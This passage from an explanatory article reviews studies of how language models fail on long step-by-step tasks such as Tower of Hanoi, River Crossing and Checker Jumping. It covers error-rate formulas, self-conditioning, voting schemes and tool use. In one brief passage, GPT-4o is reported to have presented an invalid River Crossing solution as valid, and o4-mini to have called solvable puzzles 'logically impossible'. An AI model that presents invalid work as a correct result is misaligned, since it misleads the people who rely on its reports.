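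Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three researchers at Pfizer, used the same arithmetic to criticize the Apple paper in *A Comment on "The Illusion of Thinking"*. They calculated that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete the 13-disk tower only 44% of the time. They argued that the accuracy collapse might be expected from a good but imperfect model, and that the Apple team should have compared its results with such a baseline.

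The rebuttal objected to this kind of calculation for assuming that models cannot notice their own limits and adapt. A reasoning model can also correct a mistake in its intermediate text before it writes the final list, in which case p^T would underestimate its chance of success. The formula could also overestimate that chance if one mistake makes the next more likely.

### Are the errors random?

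Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that DeepSeek R1 collapsed on smaller puzzles when they turned off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero. On Tower of Hanoi, it collapsed one disk earlier. In Blocks World, it collapsed at 4 blocks without sampling and at 30 with it. If R1's mistakes were just unlucky draws, turning off sampling should have removed most of them. Instead, its most likely continuation was often wrong, and sampling sometimes moved it onto a better one.

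Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate fits the data poorly. They propose that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when choosing the next one, and that the model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error passes a threshold. Because the tokens in a repetitive task are similar, the errors tend to push in the same direction, so the typical size of the accumulated error grows in proportion to the task's length, c.

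Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which reflects the noise per token, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

They tested the general formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks included addition, reversing a list and Tower of Hanoi. The formula fit the results closely in most cases but failed completely in one.

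The table applies both formulas to an imaginary model that solves half of all seven-disk towers.

| Disks | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 71% | 94% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 25% | 16% |
| 9 | 6% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 1% |

The last column resembles the Apple results, with near-perfect scores on five disks and near-zero scores on nine. Yet the formula describes a smooth decline, which looks sudden partly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A sudden drop on a graph of scores against disks is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached a fundamental barrier.

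### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

Sinha and colleagues tested long sequences of steps with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning turned off, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

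Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones after a long but correct history, but a history full of errors still made them less accurate. They suggest that the effect comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

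Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, these models worked through each turn without seeing their intermediate text from earlier turns, so the experiment doesn't show that a reasoning model can recover from a mistake in the middle of one long reply, which is what the Apple test required.

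### How far do models get in a single reply?

Reasoning models can carry out many more steps in one reply than ordinary models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without intermediate text, the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six words. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the constant-error formula, GPT-5's result implies about 99.99% accuracy per step.

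Adding numbers is more forgiving than solving Tower of Hanoi because a model can add them in any order or in separate groups, whereas each Hanoi move depends on the position the previous one left. GPT-5's score therefore doesn't mean it could write out the 2,047 moves for 11 disks, but it does show how quickly the feasible number of steps can change from one model to the next.

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) used a task in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Each prompt gives two starting numbers and an arithmetic operation for every step. Across 15 open models, average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Accuracy was also 24 percentage points lower when a step could use results from up to seven steps back.

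Some of the decline came from models skipping steps or not finishing, as critics of the Apple paper had suspected, and not only from mistakes in calculation. Between the shortest and longest procedures, the share of replies with an answer in the required format fell by about 25 percentage points. Many models also wrote out fewer steps than the prompt contained, and in one small Qwen model this became 54 percentage points more common. The steps also differed in difficulty, since repeated multiplication could produce numbers with well over a hundred digits.

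Panda and colleagues also checked whether models corrected wrong answers later in the same reply. Counting those corrections raised average accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points. The models may have caught mistakes earlier in their intermediate text, but they hardly ever corrected an answer after giving it.

Newer commercial models show the same pattern. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping and six other puzzles. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the puzzle. Writing more intermediate text did not reliably improve accuracy.

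Utsho and colleagues interpret abrupt drops as a sign of shallow pattern matching, arguing that real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually. But their own analysis of Tower of Hanoi shows that a constant chance of error per move also produces a sharp collapse, because the number of moves grows so fast as disks are added. A model that understood the method perfectly but made rare slips would fail in the same way. They also define the collapse point as the place where accuracy falls most steeply, which exists on any declining curve, even a gradual one.

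*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports the most extreme failures by models working without tools. It tested them on problems unlike those in their training data. At a reasoning depth of 127, Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 each solved 3 problems out of 100. At 255, Sol solved one and Opus none, which is about what a trivial guessing strategy would score. All the requests at these depths ran to completion, so technical failures were not the cause. But each problem gave the model 32 labelled examples to work from, so the task may require more than carrying out a known procedure.

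### What happens when models make one move at a time?

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the resulting position. They ran ten trials at each size, on towers of 3 to 10 disks. The replies were too short for the output limit to matter, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse and had trouble with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

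In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) used a program to track the disks for the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 chose one move at a time, and the program carried out legal moves, blocked illegal ones and reported the new position. Accuracy collapsed at fewer disks than when the same models wrote the whole solution at once, and the models often got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact number of disks at which accuracy collapsed is uncertain.

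By contrast, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. In each call, they gave the model only the solution method, the current position and the previous move, and had it produce a single move.

The difference in instructions probably explains much of the gap. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept Apple's original prompt almost unchanged, so Gemini had the rules but no method. Su and colleagues wanted to see how models search for a solution, and their prompts also included the full history of moves. That history may have encouraged the loops, since Sinha and colleagues found that ordinary models make more mistakes when they see their own earlier ones.

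Meyerson and colleagues also checked every move by voting. They asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors agree on one wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

The model's error rate on short replies was on the order of one in a thousand. At that rate, the model would almost certainly fail to make a million correct moves in a row without voting. Voting cuts the chance of an error on each move to about one in a billion, which gives the model about a 99.9% chance of solving the whole tower.

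An ordinary program split up the task, passed along the position and counted the votes, so this result doesn't show that gpt-4.1-mini could write a long solution by itself. But Meyerson and colleagues also measured the error rate on single moves, and it did not rise as they added disks. The individual moves of a large tower are evidently no harder than those of a small one for a model that has the method and only the current position. So when models fail partway through the list, the likely cause is having to produce it all in one reply. This is still an inference for the models in the Apple paper, because Apple did not test them this way.

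### Some steps are harder than others

The same approach works less well on Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the solution method for both puzzles and asked for one step at a time, without tools. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. On Checker Jumping, it was almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few.

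Voting cannot fix a step on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer. The models generally chose a good move but then copied the new board incorrectly. With 13 checkers a side, o4-mini would leave a checker out of a long row of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 would add one. Numbering the checkers might prevent this, though Pushkin and Abbé did not test that. The hard steps differed from model to model, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from each model's tendencies than from the puzzle's logic.

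They addressed this by giving the model a little more context. When its votes on a step disagreed, they asked it to write out eight steps at once, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and combined the answers. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers a side, which take 195 moves, and GPT-5.2 solved all of its puzzles with 16 a side, which take 288 moves. The models in the Apple paper had failed at 24 moves, but they had worked in a single reply without voting.

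### River Crossing without the impossible puzzles

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also repeated the River Crossing test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. They conclude that Apple's poor results on this puzzle came from the unsolvable cases.

That conclusion doesn't account for the size of the boat. With four seats, the same round trip can be repeated, so the solution for 100 pairs takes 197 trips but follows a single pattern. The models Apple tested had mostly failed with three pairs and a two-seat boat, and Gemini's success with a larger boat cannot explain those failures.

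Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with two-person boats, in which at most three pairs can cross. If the tests included three pairs, Gemini succeeded where Apple's models had failed, and the difference between the models explains why. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs in a three-person boat. Five pairs can cross in 11 trips, and Gemini had more difficulty with those than with a repetitive solution of 197 trips, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine what a model can execute.

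### What changes when models have tools?

Khan and colleagues tested models on River Crossing with and without the ability to run Python programs. Without it, o4-mini could not get five pairs across in a three-person boat, and it sometimes labelled solvable puzzles "logically impossible". Both o4-mini and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved that puzzle when they could run Python, typically by writing a program that searched through the possible positions.

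The two models differed on 20 pairs with a boat for four, where a full search takes too long. GPT-4o used a faulty shortcut and presented an invalid solution. O4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it switched to moving complete pairs after a program simulated the plan and exposed the mistake. The rebuttal refers to this kind of adaptation, though here it depended on running the program. Khan and colleagues describe individual sessions and give no success rates.

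*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* reports a success rate on deep problems of 44 out of 50, or 88%, with tools, even with failed requests counted as wrong answers, compared with about 1% without tools. The program performs the exact steps, so this result is little evidence of how well the model could execute them itself. But it does show that a model that executes steps poorly on its own can still solve a long problem with tools.

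Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR that the length of the software tasks leading models could finish half the time was doubling every seven months. Under the constant-error formula, a model that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step doubles the number of steps it can finish half the time, from 69 to 138. But a model that can run its code, see an error and try again does not need a flawless sequence, so some of the growth in task length may come from better recovery from mistakes.
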